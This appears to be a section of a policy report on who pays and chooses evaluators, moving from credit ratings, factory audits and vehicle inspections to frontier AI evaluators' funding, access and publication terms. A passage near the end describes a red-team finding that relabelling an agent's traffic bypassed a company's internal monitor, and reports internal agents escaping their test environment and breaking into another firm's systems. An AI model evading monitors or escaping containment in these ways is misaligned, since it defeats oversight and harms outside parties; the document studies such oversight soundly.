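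If this result holds outside the laboratory, a client could keep paying as long as somebody else chose the evaluator. That reform would be much easier than finding a new source of money, and it is close to what Gujarat now does. However, the experiment's failure to find an effect of payment does not prove that there is none. A participant with a few dollars at stake also has less reason to consider the payer's wishes than a firm that depends on the fee.

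Two experiments on financial auditing also support taking the choice of auditor away from the client. In *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, Mayhew and Pike (2004) set up small markets and varied who could hire and fire the auditor. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors had this power instead of managers. *Does regulator designation of auditors improve independence?* reports an experiment in which 81 practising auditors in eastern China were more independent when a regulator appointed the auditor. However, they were answering a survey and had no real client to lose.

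### Bias in people who are trying to be accurate

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, argue that working for someone can change what an evaluator believes. Economists usually assume instead that the evaluator knows the truth and decides whether to report it.

Their first experiment used 139 auditors from one of the four largest American accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer. Half the auditors were told that the company had hired them, and half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time, and the second group did so 21% of the time.

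The difference of eight percentage points is modest, about 0.4 standard deviations, but the auditors had nothing to gain from either answer. They also had reason to be on guard against bias, since all of them had recently left Arthur Andersen after its collapse and the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias". When the auditors gave their own view of the correct figures, the company's auditors were again somewhat more favourable, but the published statistics for this gap are inconsistent. The test statistic implies a probability of about 5% that chance alone would produce such a gap, while the paper reports 8%.

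The second experiment involved 112 members of the public. In groups of four, they played the buyer and seller of an invented company and an adviser to each. After advising their clients, the advisers privately told the experimenter what they thought the company was worth. They earned an extra $3 if their estimate was within $3 million of a panel of professors' valuation, which was $14 million. Sellers' advisers gave an average estimate of $17.6 million and buyers' advisers $9.8 million, even though neither client would see the estimates.

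The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but not by how much. Buyers' advisers thought that it had lowered their estimates by $130,000 on average, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'. Some advisers had a fixed fee, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them afterwards. These differences had no significant effect on the private estimates, but with fewer than 20 advisers on each kind of pay, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

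In a third experiment, with another 112 people, every adviser received a fixed fee of $9. The gap between the two sides was smaller but still clear, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. The gap did not differ significantly between advisers who had chatted with their client and those who had never met theirs. More than half of the advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors, but only a quarter were.

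A fixed fee therefore may not be enough to make an evaluator impartial, and a bonus for accuracy may have little effect on someone who already believes they are accurate. But $3 is a very small reward for overcoming a bias. The advisers had also just helped one side in a negotiation, so they were less neutral than an auditor is supposed to be.

The social audit experiment found a different cause. Auditors chosen by the supplier were no more likely than others to believe that its practices were good, but seemed to be returning a favour. This would make the problem easier to solve, because an evaluator the client did not choose owes it no favour. If the bias is in the evaluator's beliefs, changing who hires it could still help, as it did with Moore and colleagues' professional auditors, but the evaluator may start to see things from the client's side during the work, whoever hired it.

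The Gujarat auditors had little room for sincere mistakes of this kind. An auditor that writes down 140 without measuring anything knows it made the number up, and the reform worked well against such fabrication. The experiment provides much less evidence about evaluators who do all the tests and then must judge whether the results are good enough.

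## Observational evidence from credit ratings, audits and inspections

Rating agencies, factory auditors and vehicle inspectors have issued millions of reports under different arrangements for choosing and paying evaluators. Unlike in the Gujarat experiment, nobody assigned these arrangements at random, and back-checks are rare. If client-paid evaluators report better results than others, a researcher therefore has to rule out other explanations, such as their clients being better.

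### Does client payment make reports more favourable?

The change to issuer-pays in the 1970s provides useful evidence because the agencies switched at different times. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in July 1974. For four years, issuers paid one agency and investors paid the other, often for ratings of the same bond. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, used Moody's rating of each bond as a benchmark for S&P's. While investors paid S&P, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once issuers paid both agencies, S&P's ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

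S&P's ratings rose by an average of about 20% of a category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a full category. Jiang and colleagues, who studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978, estimate that this lowered the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring high fees or whose issuers had weaker credit. A recession or a general change in the bond market would have affected Moody's ratings too, so any other explanation would have to involve something that happened only to S&P, in about 1974, and mattered only for those bonds.

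Better information is one possible explanation for the disappearance of the gap. An issuer that pays for a rating may also share private financial information with the agency, and S&P might previously have been too harsh on weaker firms that it knew only from their published accounts. The disappearance of the gap doesn't show whether S&P's standard was more accurate before or after the switch. The switch also let issuers withhold fees, so it can't separate the effect of being paid by issuers from the effect of issuers being able to take their business away.

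More recently, Badoer, Demiroglu and James compared S&P with Egan-Jones, a smaller agency that charged investors, in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*. They caution that the two agencies may disagree because they model risk differently. (James discloses that S&P once retained him as a paid expert in litigation.) It is hard to tell a lenient rater from one with a different method unless a single agency changes who pays it.

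Egan-Jones may also have had a bias of its own. Fazeli's 2020 working paper, *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, finds that the agency tended to upgrade higher-yielding bonds. Regulated investors have to hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so an upgrade lets them earn the higher yield without the extra capital. This fits Cole and Cooley's point that some users prefer inflated ratings. But an agency would also upgrade high-yield bonds if it believed investors were overestimating their risk, so the pattern is only suggestive.

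Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed a larger sample of 16,795 audits of working conditions at 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried out all the audits between 2004 and 2009 for brands that bought the factories' goods. The brand paid for some audits, and the factory or an intermediary paid for others. The researchers counted reported violations of rules on matters such as child labour, working hours and fire safety. They compared audits of the same factory so that lasting differences between factories would not distort the result. They also adjusted for many features of the audit, including the number of previous audits at the factory.

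| Difference between audits | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| Factory or intermediary pays, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| A team member has audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, instead of all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, instead of all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course for the best-trained member | 2% more |

When the factory or an intermediary paid, the average number of violations reported fell from 6.5 to 5.9. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance summary of an earlier version of the study, concluded that this supports the case against letting organisations pay their own auditors. The result does support that case, but the payer was only a control variable in a study about the auditors themselves. The estimate depends on factories where the payer changed from one audit to the next, and a brand might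 have passed the bill to factories whose conditions it thought had improved. Interviewees told the researchers that brands did not decide on that basis.

Brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, and in most cases they seem to have chosen the auditor too, so the 8% estimate may be close to the effect of payment alone. The laboratory experiment on social audits found no such effect. Still, 8% is small compared with the gap in Gujarat, where plants both chose and paid their auditors. If the estimates in the table are right, a brand would gain about as much from never sending an all-male audit team as from paying for audits instead of having factories pay.

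### Does competition between evaluators help?

Moody's and S&P dominated the rating of American corporate bonds for most of the 20th century. Between 1997 and 2007, a third agency, Fitch, grew from less than a tenth of the ratings in a typical industry to about a third, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used these differences between industries to test whether stronger competition from Fitch made Moody's and S&P's ratings more accurate.

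The older agencies' ratings rose where Fitch gained more market share. A typical increase in Fitch's share was associated with a one-notch upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one firm in five. Comparing each firm with itself over time and adjusting for its accounts reduced this to one in nine, and the result was then only weakly significant. Ratings also became less closely related to the yields investors demanded.

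The ratings also became worse at predicting default. When Fitch's share was low, firms that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms it rated investment grade. When Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. Inflated ratings would produce this pattern, because weak firms wrongly rated investment grade would raise that group's default rate. However, these figures come from one version of the analysis, and only about 1% of the observations, fewer than 200, were followed by a default.

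Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch might have grown in industries where ratings would have deteriorated anyway. Fitch's market share was unrelated to an industry's profits or its demand for debt. Accounting ratios predicted default just as well where Fitch had a large share, so these industries were not unusually hard to assess. Becker and Milbourn also forecast Fitch's share using only its position in 1995, and used the forecasts as an instrument that later events could not have influenced.

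In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used the same measure of competition as Becker and Milbourn but allowed for unobserved differences between industries that might have affected both Fitch's growth and the ratings. When they did, the relationship between competition and ratings disappeared. Becker and Milbourn had also made some allowance for such differences, so their finding seems to depend on how this is done. It would be unwise to base a general case against competition on the evidence from Fitch.

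The mechanism is also uncertain. Ratings shopping can't explain the rise, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every corporate bond that Fitch did, and they tended to rate those bonds lower when Fitch also rated them. Becker and Milbourn think competition may have reduced the future profits that give an agency a reason to rate honestly. But Moody's revenue rose from $457 million in 1997 to almost $2.3 billion in 2007, so if Fitch did reduce what Moody's had to lose, it was only compared with the even faster growth Moody's would otherwise have had.

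Vehicle inspections give clearer evidence, because a car owner who fails at one station can drive to the next. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues found in *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013) that emissions testers were more lenient when they faced more competition. The main difficulty with such a comparison is that areas with many stations may also have different cars from areas with few.

Barahona, Montero and Skorin, in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets with Externalities*, study what happens when a new vehicle inspection station opens in Chile, using more than 15 million inspections of vehicles at least ten years old. When a competitor opens, a vehicle's chance of passing at the existing station rises by nearly ten percentage points. Some of this rise might occur because owners of dirty cars move to the new station, but the researchers limit that problem by tracking individual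 vehicles by licence plate. New stations also tend to open where the number of vehicles is growing, which calls for caution, though that growth would not obviously make old cars pass more often.

Barahona and colleagues find that in Chile, giving each local market to a single vehicle inspection firm lowers approval rates and permanently reduces emissions, without worsening service quality. Firms can still compete for the contract, but drivers can no longer threaten to go to another inspector. Strausz's model also supports using a single certifier, because its future profits are larger, but in Chile it may matter more that drivers have no alternative.

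Pierce and Snyder report in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that vehicle emissions results drop off abruptly at the legal limit, much as the Gujarat auditors' readings bunched just below theirs. When one state tightened its standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately. Some owners will have repaired their cars, but it is unlikely that so many did so at once. Pierce and Snyder counted 27 US states that licensed several private testing firms, 11 that ran the stations themselves, and only one that licensed a private monopoly.

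Drivers are an extreme case, because they want the certificate and other people breathe the fumes. A hospital that buys a model has some interest in whether the certificate is true, so competition among evaluators would do less damage, provided that the hospital could tell a strict evaluator from a lenient one.

### Competition from outside the certification market

An evaluator can also lose business to an alternative that makes its reports unnecessary. A company that needs money can sell bonds, which need a rating, or borrow from a bank, which does its own investigation. *Competition in lending and credit ratings* (Ahmed, 2014), a Federal Reserve staff working paper, models a monopoly rating agency that prefers to sell vague ratings, which weak issuers like because vagueness lets them hide among stronger ones. If bank loans become cheap, the agency makes its ratings more informative to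 keep the strongest issuers, because if they left it would lose both their fees and the good name they give to everyone it rates.

Ahmed tests this with two events. In 1989, the collapse of the investment bank Drexel Burnham Lambert temporarily shut the market for high-yield bonds, so riskier companies had to seek bank loans. In 1994, a federal law made it easier for banks to operate across state lines, which mainly helped young companies that had been confined to local lenders. He measures how informative ratings are by how much less interest a company pays for each additional notch in its rating, after adjusting for what investors could already see.

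After Drexel's collapse, an unexpected notch was worth 0.20 to 0.24 percentage points more to high-yield issuers, an increase of about half the average value of a notch. The value of a notch did not change significantly for safer issuers. After the banking law, ratings also came to matter more for young companies but not for middle-aged ones. In both cases, ratings became more informative for the group that gained a better alternative.

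But Ahmed measures how strongly investors reacted to ratings, and that reaction can change even if the ratings do not. After a crash in risky bonds, frightened investors may demand more extra yield for each step down the rating scale. Ahmed gets similar results when he uses proportional differences in yields, which partly answers this objection. The Drexel result also shrinks and becomes statistically insignificant when he widens the window to five years. The banking result is the better of the two tests because it lasts longer and the law did not frighten investors.

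These findings are compatible with those from vehicle inspections, because the outcome depends on which clients can leave and what they would leave for. A driver with a choice of stations looks for the most lenient one, and a weak borrower with a choice of agencies may do the same. In Ahmed's model, however, the strong borrowers threaten to leave, and a more favourable report for everybody would not keep them.

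### Rotation and second opinions

Evaluators seem to give long-standing clients more favorable reports. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, finds that firms that have been with a rating agency longer get better ratings than otherwise similar firms but do not default less often. If the better ratings reflected what the agency had learned about its clients, those firms should have defaulted less. The benefit was larger for firms with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors apparently noticed, since they paid less for these firms' bonds than the ratings would suggest.

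Firms were not randomly assigned to long or short relationships with agencies, and a firm that gets a generous rating has less reason to leave. Longer relationships may therefore show more generous ratings partly because firms with generous ratings stay. If so, forcing clients to change agencies would achieve less than the comparison implies.

Short and colleagues studied individual auditors rather than firms and found that audit teams reported 4% fewer violations when a member had been to the factory before. The returning auditor may have become friendly with the managers, or may have looked for the same problems as last time. The researchers couldn't separate these explanations with their data, but sending a new auditor would help with both problems.

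In the factory audits, auditors' general experience mattered more than their familiarity with the factory, which weakens the usual argument that rotation wastes expertise. On the published estimates, a team whose longest-serving member had five years at the auditing company reported roughly a fifth more violations than one whose longest-serving member had one year, though the benefit shrank with each additional year. A company that moves experienced auditors from one factory to another keeps this advantage, but it may be lost if a rule forces the client to change companies. Familiarity does save time, as several managers told the researchers, and a complicated AI system may take much longer to learn than a garment factory.

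Rotating evaluators does little to reduce moral hazard if the client picks the next one. Under Gujarat's old three-year limit on auditors' terms, each new auditor had the same reason to please the client as the previous one.

A second opinion also has limits. Moody's and S&P each rate nearly all American corporate bonds, yet S&P's ratings rose when it began to charge issuers and, if Becker and Milbourn are right, both agencies' ratings rose where Fitch grew. The agencies issue separate ratings, whereas joint auditors share the work and sign a single opinion. Joint auditors can challenge each other before they publish, but each can also leave the difficult parts to the other.

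A change to a widely used bond index shows how the rule for combining ratings can encourage issuers to shop for favorable ones. Until July 2005, Lehman Brothers classed a bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so it counted as investment grade only if both agencies rated it that way. Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings. If only one of the first two agencies rated a bond investment grade, Fitch's rating now determined its class. An issuer in that position had a reason to hire Fitch, whose ratings of the same bonds were on average 0.2 notches higher.

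### Checking the evaluators

In the factory audits, unannounced visits found only 0.2 more violations than announced ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These visits surprised the factory but did not test the auditor, as Gujarat's back-checks did.

Public inspection of financial auditors lies somewhere in between. In the United States, a board created by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and its inspectors work largely from the auditor's files. They can find missing evidence or a test that nobody carried out, the fault that the SEC and shareholders alleged most often in Rajgopal and colleagues' sample. They are less likely to discover that an auditor saw a problem and left it out of the file. A fall in the number of faults they find can mean better audits or just better paperwork. Telling which requires a later check that does not depend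 on the file, such as whether the company had to correct its accounts.

### How large firms differ from the groups in the theory

Most testers at large evaluation firms are employees on wages, although the firms may look like the groups in the theory of pooled pay. If a certificate turns out to be wrong, the firm pays, and the tester may have left years earlier.

Employees also cannot all watch one another. The company that conducted the factory audits had several hundred employees in many countries. For 300 employees to each check every other would take 89,700 checks. Managers assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, and few managers worried about sending the same auditor back to a factory. Brands could have influenced the choice of auditor, but very few tried.

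A large firm has more to lose from a scandal than a small one, and any one client matters less to it. However, the person who signs the report may have different incentives from the firm. Suppose a partnership makes $20 million a year and values its future profits at $180 million. If a false certificate has a 5% chance of destroying the firm, issuing one costs the partners $9 million on average, far more than any ordinary client is worth. A partner with a 1% share bears only $90,000 of that. If the firm pays the partner a $150,000 bonus for keeping the client, the partner gains from signing.

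The other partners would bear the remaining $8.9 million, so they have good reason to review the work before it goes out. How carefully they do so depends partly on what they could lose. In a limited liability partnership, partners generally don't have to pay from their own savings for a colleague's negligence, which makes joining a large firm safer but gives them less reason to watch one another. Peer review inside the firm can partly make up for this if the reviewer can delay a report and doesn't depend on the partner under review for future work. The factory audits and bond studies don't vary these arrangements, so they can't show how much difference liability or internal review makes.

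Outside owners create another conflict of interest. After Moody's became a listed company in 2000, two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5% of it. In *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of bonds from companies in which the two investors had important stakes. Moody's ratings were more favourable, and the gap was wider when the stake was larger or had been held longer. Kedia and colleagues report that neither the companies' characteristics nor better information at Moody's explains the difference. This addresses the possibility that the two investors had chosen sound companies and Moody's had recognised their soundness before S&P did.

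## Disclosures and contracts: who pays evaluators of AI systems

Moody's was a listed company, so researchers could look up its largest shareholders. Many evaluators of AI models are nonprofits or private firms, whose funding is harder to trace. One place to start is the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests.

### What system cards reveal

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, covers 75 public system cards for frontier models, the most capable of their time. It traces every evaluation in them to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, meaning the developer tested its own model. The other 166 or so average just over two per card. The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' cards, and some receive money from developers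 whose models they help assess.

The funding for this outside work comes largely from a small set of foundations, companies and governments. Some concentration would occur by chance. If 100 evaluations each drew a funder at random from 20 equally likely ones, the average funder would have five, but the most frequently drawn would probably have nine or ten. The study finds that the actual concentration is significantly greater than chance alone would produce. This may be because few institutions are willing to pay for this kind of work, so it doesn't show that funders influence the results. But a change of mind at one or two funders could affect a large part of the outside testing.

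Private funders can also help pay for tests that governments run. Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker, helped fund tests of biology research and hacking skills that the British and American governments' AI institutes later used on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, an Oxford paper, notes that the boundary between developing an evaluation and conducting it is sometimes blurred, so a count of who ran each test can leave out who built it.

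The map shows only what evaluators and funders disclose, so developers may fund more of the evaluators than it shows. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, has a policy that sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and covers its funding and its relationships with AI companies (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). METR publishes a list of its main donors, but evaluators decide how much of this information to release. Developers also write the system cards, so an outside assessment that a developer commissioned but left out of its card would not be among the 519.

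*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes, as a partial remedy, that every evaluation report state who the auditor is, what access and resources the auditor had, how the auditor protected the integrity of the process, and who reviewed the work.

### Evaluators that charge developers

Some evaluators openly work for a fee. Apollo Research states in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) that it generally asks clients to pay a fair market price, at least until the field finds a better mechanism. It refuses pay that depends on the outcome of its work, as well as separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also keeps anyone with a financial interest in a developer off that developer's evaluation.

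An evaluator that charges the full price, enough to cover its staff, can at least afford to do the work. Gujarat's auditors often earned less than a proper audit cost, and many of them probably skipped measurements. Apollo's ban on separate grants also removes a convenient way to disguise a reward. But a developer can still reward an evaluator by hiring it again, and Apollo's published rules do not limit how much of its income may come from one client.

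SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests whether models could help someone cause biological harm, asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money for other assessments. Its policy is to state in every public report whether it received funding. It also belongs to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that has proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, pay that depends on results, and recusal (*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, 2026).

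A ban on pay that depends on results prevents a developer from offering an evaluator more for a passing result, which is roughly how bond issuers rewarded rating agencies. Taken literally, the ban might also rule out withholding part of a fee until later evidence confirms the report, although that payment would depend on the report's accuracy rather than on whether the developer liked it.

Developers also buy help from general consultancies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists Deloitte, Signature Science, SecureBio and Faculty in its summary of one developer's biological tests.

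Some outside work of this kind is not really a check on the developer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, lists several purposes for outside assessments in its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), such as confirming safety claims, adding an independent method and supplying expertise. It also describes assessments meant to design a test in a specialised field or to add capacity when testing is busiest. A firm that does this work is closer to temporary staff than to an auditor, even if a count of system cards includes it as a third-party evaluator.

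An evaluator can also have a financial interest in AI companies without taking fees from them. Epoch AI, a research organisation, promises in *Support us* to disclose industry sponsorship and data agreements, and aims to charge its partners at least as much as industry consultants would. It also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor shares, within a diversified portfolio. One test result is unlikely to change the portfolio's value much, but a rule that recuses staff with a stake in a developer would not cover shares the organisation itself owns.

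### Evaluators that refuse fees

METR relies on donations. As of late 2026, it said it had not accepted funding from AI companies and could not take donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute, a British government body that also tests models. METR gets a small part of its income from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office.

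OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given METR access to their models and free tokens, the units of text by which AI companies meter the use of their models. METR uses a significant number of these tokens, for evaluations, research and engineering. An earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, mentions gifts of "compute credits" and says that METR did not yet have formal arrangements with commitments on access.

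Free tokens are a payment in kind. Suppose an evaluator raises $4 million a year from donors and uses free tokens that would otherwise cost it $1 million. If the companies withdrew the tokens, it would have to raise a quarter more or test less. Providing tokens may cost a developer much less than the list price, so it can gain goodwill at little expense. But an evaluator can't pay salaries with tokens, and one that gets them from five companies can survive losing one of those suppliers. An evaluator that needs access to an unreleased model is more vulnerable, because only that model's developer can provide it.

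Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small to sustain a large field. Donors can also prefer certain findings. A foundation that gives money because it worries about AI may be more willing to renew a grant after an alarming report than after a reassuring one.

Public institutes can pay for evaluations with tax money, but public and private funding often mix. The AI Security Institute gives money to METR. Founders Pledge, which directs private charitable donations, reports a $200,000 grant to Apart Research for a sprint team within a six-month task force that tests whether models manipulate people. The European AI Office wanted the results before its enforcement powers took effect in August. A public institute needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, unless the law gives it a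 right to do so.

### Who sets the terms

Even a developer that doesn't pay its evaluators can decide which ones get access, what they may examine and when. The Frontier Model Forum describes a process in which the developer's own teams assess what a model can do and whether its safeguards are adequate, and outsiders supplement this work "where appropriate".

Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, point out that a developer may be more willing to commission a one-off review when it expects good news. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that even evidence of dangerous capabilities can be good news for developers, because a model that is good at hacking or planning looks like a powerful product. Developers can promote such findings by choosing who gets access and what to feature in a system card. A bond issuer always wants a higher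 rating, but an AI developer might welcome a report that its model is dangerously capable and resent one that its safeguards are weak.

How much access an evaluator has can matter as much as its motives. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking some of the systems that monitor the company's internal AI agents. METR found that the monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Changing one setting relabelled an agent's traffic so that it bypassed the monitor. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Even a diligent, fully independent evaluator would almost certainly have missed it if it could only send questions to the finished model.

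That engagement was a one-off pilot with a tentative plan for a follow-up. Evaluators had even less time at OpenAI, whose internal agents had escaped their test environment in July 2026 and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, planned to investigate on site for two days. OpenAI agreed to two further visits to clear up questions, which brought the total to six days. Charnock and colleagues report that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

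Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels, by how much the auditor must take on trust from the company. They place the best existing practice on the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which evaluate AI systems, as well as of the AI Underwriting Company and the testing firm UL Solutions. All of these organizations could gain work if audits became routine. The Frontier Model Forum's members have the opposite interest, since they would have to submit to the audits and probably pay for them. Charnock and colleagues work mainly at research institutes, but four of the eight also signed the paper by Brundage and colleagues, so the two papers are not entirely independent.

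### Confidentiality and publication

Developers have legitimate reasons to want secrecy. An evaluator with deep access may learn things that would help a competitor or a thief. Its notes can also become evidence. Charnock and colleagues cite a federal court order requiring the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. A developer that expects such an order may not want the findings written down.

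Evaluators also withhold information from developers. SecureBio keeps some test questions private and compares a model's performance on them with its performance on the rest. A large gap suggests that the model saw the rest in training. When SecureBio runs tests for a company, it reports only summary figures and doesn't share the solutions, so that the developer can't tune the model to pass particular tasks.

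Control over publication is harder to justify on grounds of secrecy alone. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), on audits of algorithms in the Global South, contrasts two cases. A funder chose to publish one audit, which informed the organisation using the system and a regional policy programme. The institution that commissioned the other could decide whether to publish it, and that audit informed nobody, although its findings were more alarming. Two cases can't establish how often this happens, and neither involved a frontier model, but any client that can keep a report to itself has the same incentive.

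An evaluator may control its conclusions but not which evidence it can publish. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR tested internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI and reviewed non-public evidence. The companies could decide which of that evidence METR disclosed, but had no say over METR's editing. Charnock and colleagues note that METR removed some supporting context without marking each omission. Readers therefore can't always tell whether a thinly supported conclusion rests on weak evidence or on strong evidence that a company withheld.

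Charnock and colleagues also discuss exit clauses, which let a developer withdraw before publication. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but they also let it suppress the reports that users most need. Suppose developers commission ten reviews under such clauses, four turn out badly, and the developers block all four. Users then see only the six good reports. If the contract still requires an announcement that each review took place, users can at least tell that four reports are missing. Charnock and colleagues would prefer that developers had no power to block publication, and recommend detailed public reports at least every three months.

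### Evaluators inside the company

In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that his company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. He promised a review team ongoing access, desks and company laptops. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access.

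The details were harder to agree on. Fearing leaks of trade secrets, both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had begun work under the new arrangement and that it was developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. The table compares these tiers with the terms of the earlier investigation at OpenAI.

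| Arrangement | What the evaluator can see | What the developer can keep out of the report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI investigation (METR and Redwood Research) | Transcripts of the agents' work, but no chance to query the model involved | Any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms |
| Anthropic, first tier (SecureBio) | Material for a narrow investigation | The whole report, because publication needs Anthropic's approval |
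| Anthropic, second tier | More information than in the first tier | Redactions, which the evaluator can challenge in public |
| Anthropic, third tier (METR) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public |

METR's publication rights are clearly better than the terms at OpenAI. If Anthropic removes a passage, METR can tell readers that it disagrees, without revealing the content. The first tier is much weaker and is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's own principles, which give developers no authority to redact unfavourable findings, because a developer that can refuse permission to publish doesn't need to redact anything. SecureBio did publish a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its current review covers the chemical and biological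 weapons chapter of Anthropic's August report, and Anthropic has said that it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterward.

The developers still select the evaluators, which worries experts who spoke to Reuters. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, notes that Anthropic likened the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in the largest banks, but banks do not choose their inspectors. METR takes no fee, but it needs Anthropic's consent to stay, so it could lose its access after a harsh report. The publicity gives it some protection, because outsiders would notice if Anthropic sent it away soon after such a report. They would be much less likely to notice if a first-tier evaluator got no further work after an unpublished review.

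A long stay may also make evaluators more sympathetic to the people they work beside. In the factory audits, teams with a returning member reported slightly fewer violations. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who are not embedded should periodically review the findings, and that evaluators could rotate, or wait before taking a job with the developer. They acknowledge that rotation is difficult because few organisations are qualified to do this work. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits.

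Anthropic supplies METR's team with hardware and office space, and METR's ban on company funding implies that donors pay the salaries. Anthropic is working on a partnership with Faculty, owned by the consulting group Accenture, which would evaluate and attack Anthropic's models. A consulting group can have other business with a developer, which was the worry about Andersen's work for Enron. Under its policy, SecureBio may either charge Anthropic for its costs or work unpaid, and it promises to state which in its public report. In the first tier, however, SecureBio publishes that report only if Anthropic approves it.

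## Which theoretical assumptions hold for AI evaluators

The finance papers of the 1980s concern agents who investigate firms, so applying their results to AI evaluators is an argument by analogy. Its strength depends on how closely AI practice matches the models' conditions. In Millon and Thakor's model, evaluators dislike risk, later checks determine their pay, the errors in those checks are independent, and evaluators can share information.

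The theory's assumptions fit AI evaluators poorly. Those that publish their terms work for fixed fees, donations or public money, and none appears to be paid according to later evidence, so they have no risky pay to pool. For now, the theory is mainly useful for judging possible future contracts.

### Formal models of AI auditing

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) comes closest to the theory of paid evaluators. In its model, auditors vote on whether a new "skill", a package that extends what a language model can do, is malicious. Each auditor earns a reward R for voting with the consensus and forfeits a stake S for voting falsely. A dishonest developer may offer a bribe B. In the one-round game, honest voting is the only stable strategy when S > R > B.

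Evaluators of frontier models would struggle to meet these conditions. In the hospital example, the evaluator made $100,000 profit per contract but stood to lose $300,000 in future profit by refusing a certificate, so the "bribe" exceeded the reward. A larger stake could make up for this only if the evaluator owned that much. Paying auditors when they agree also works only if most of them get the answer right, which they won't if they all share a blind spot.

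*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) uses an inspection game, in which one player decides whether to cheat and the other whether to check. The paper's players are both language models, but the logic also fits a developer and an evaluator. Suppose a developer saves $100,000 by neglecting a safeguard and pays a $500,000 penalty if the evaluator checks. Checking costs the evaluator $10,000, and the evaluator earns $100,000 for each violation found. In equilibrium, the evaluator checks 20% of the time and the developer cheats 10% of the time. If a regulator doubles the penalty, the evaluator checks only 10% of the time, and the developer cheats as often as before.

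In this game, cheating falls only if the evaluator earns more for finding violations or can check more easily. A developer that pays its own evaluator has little reason to offer more for finding them. The paper also cites Bova and colleagues, who find that incentives for vigilance decline in AI auditing markets.

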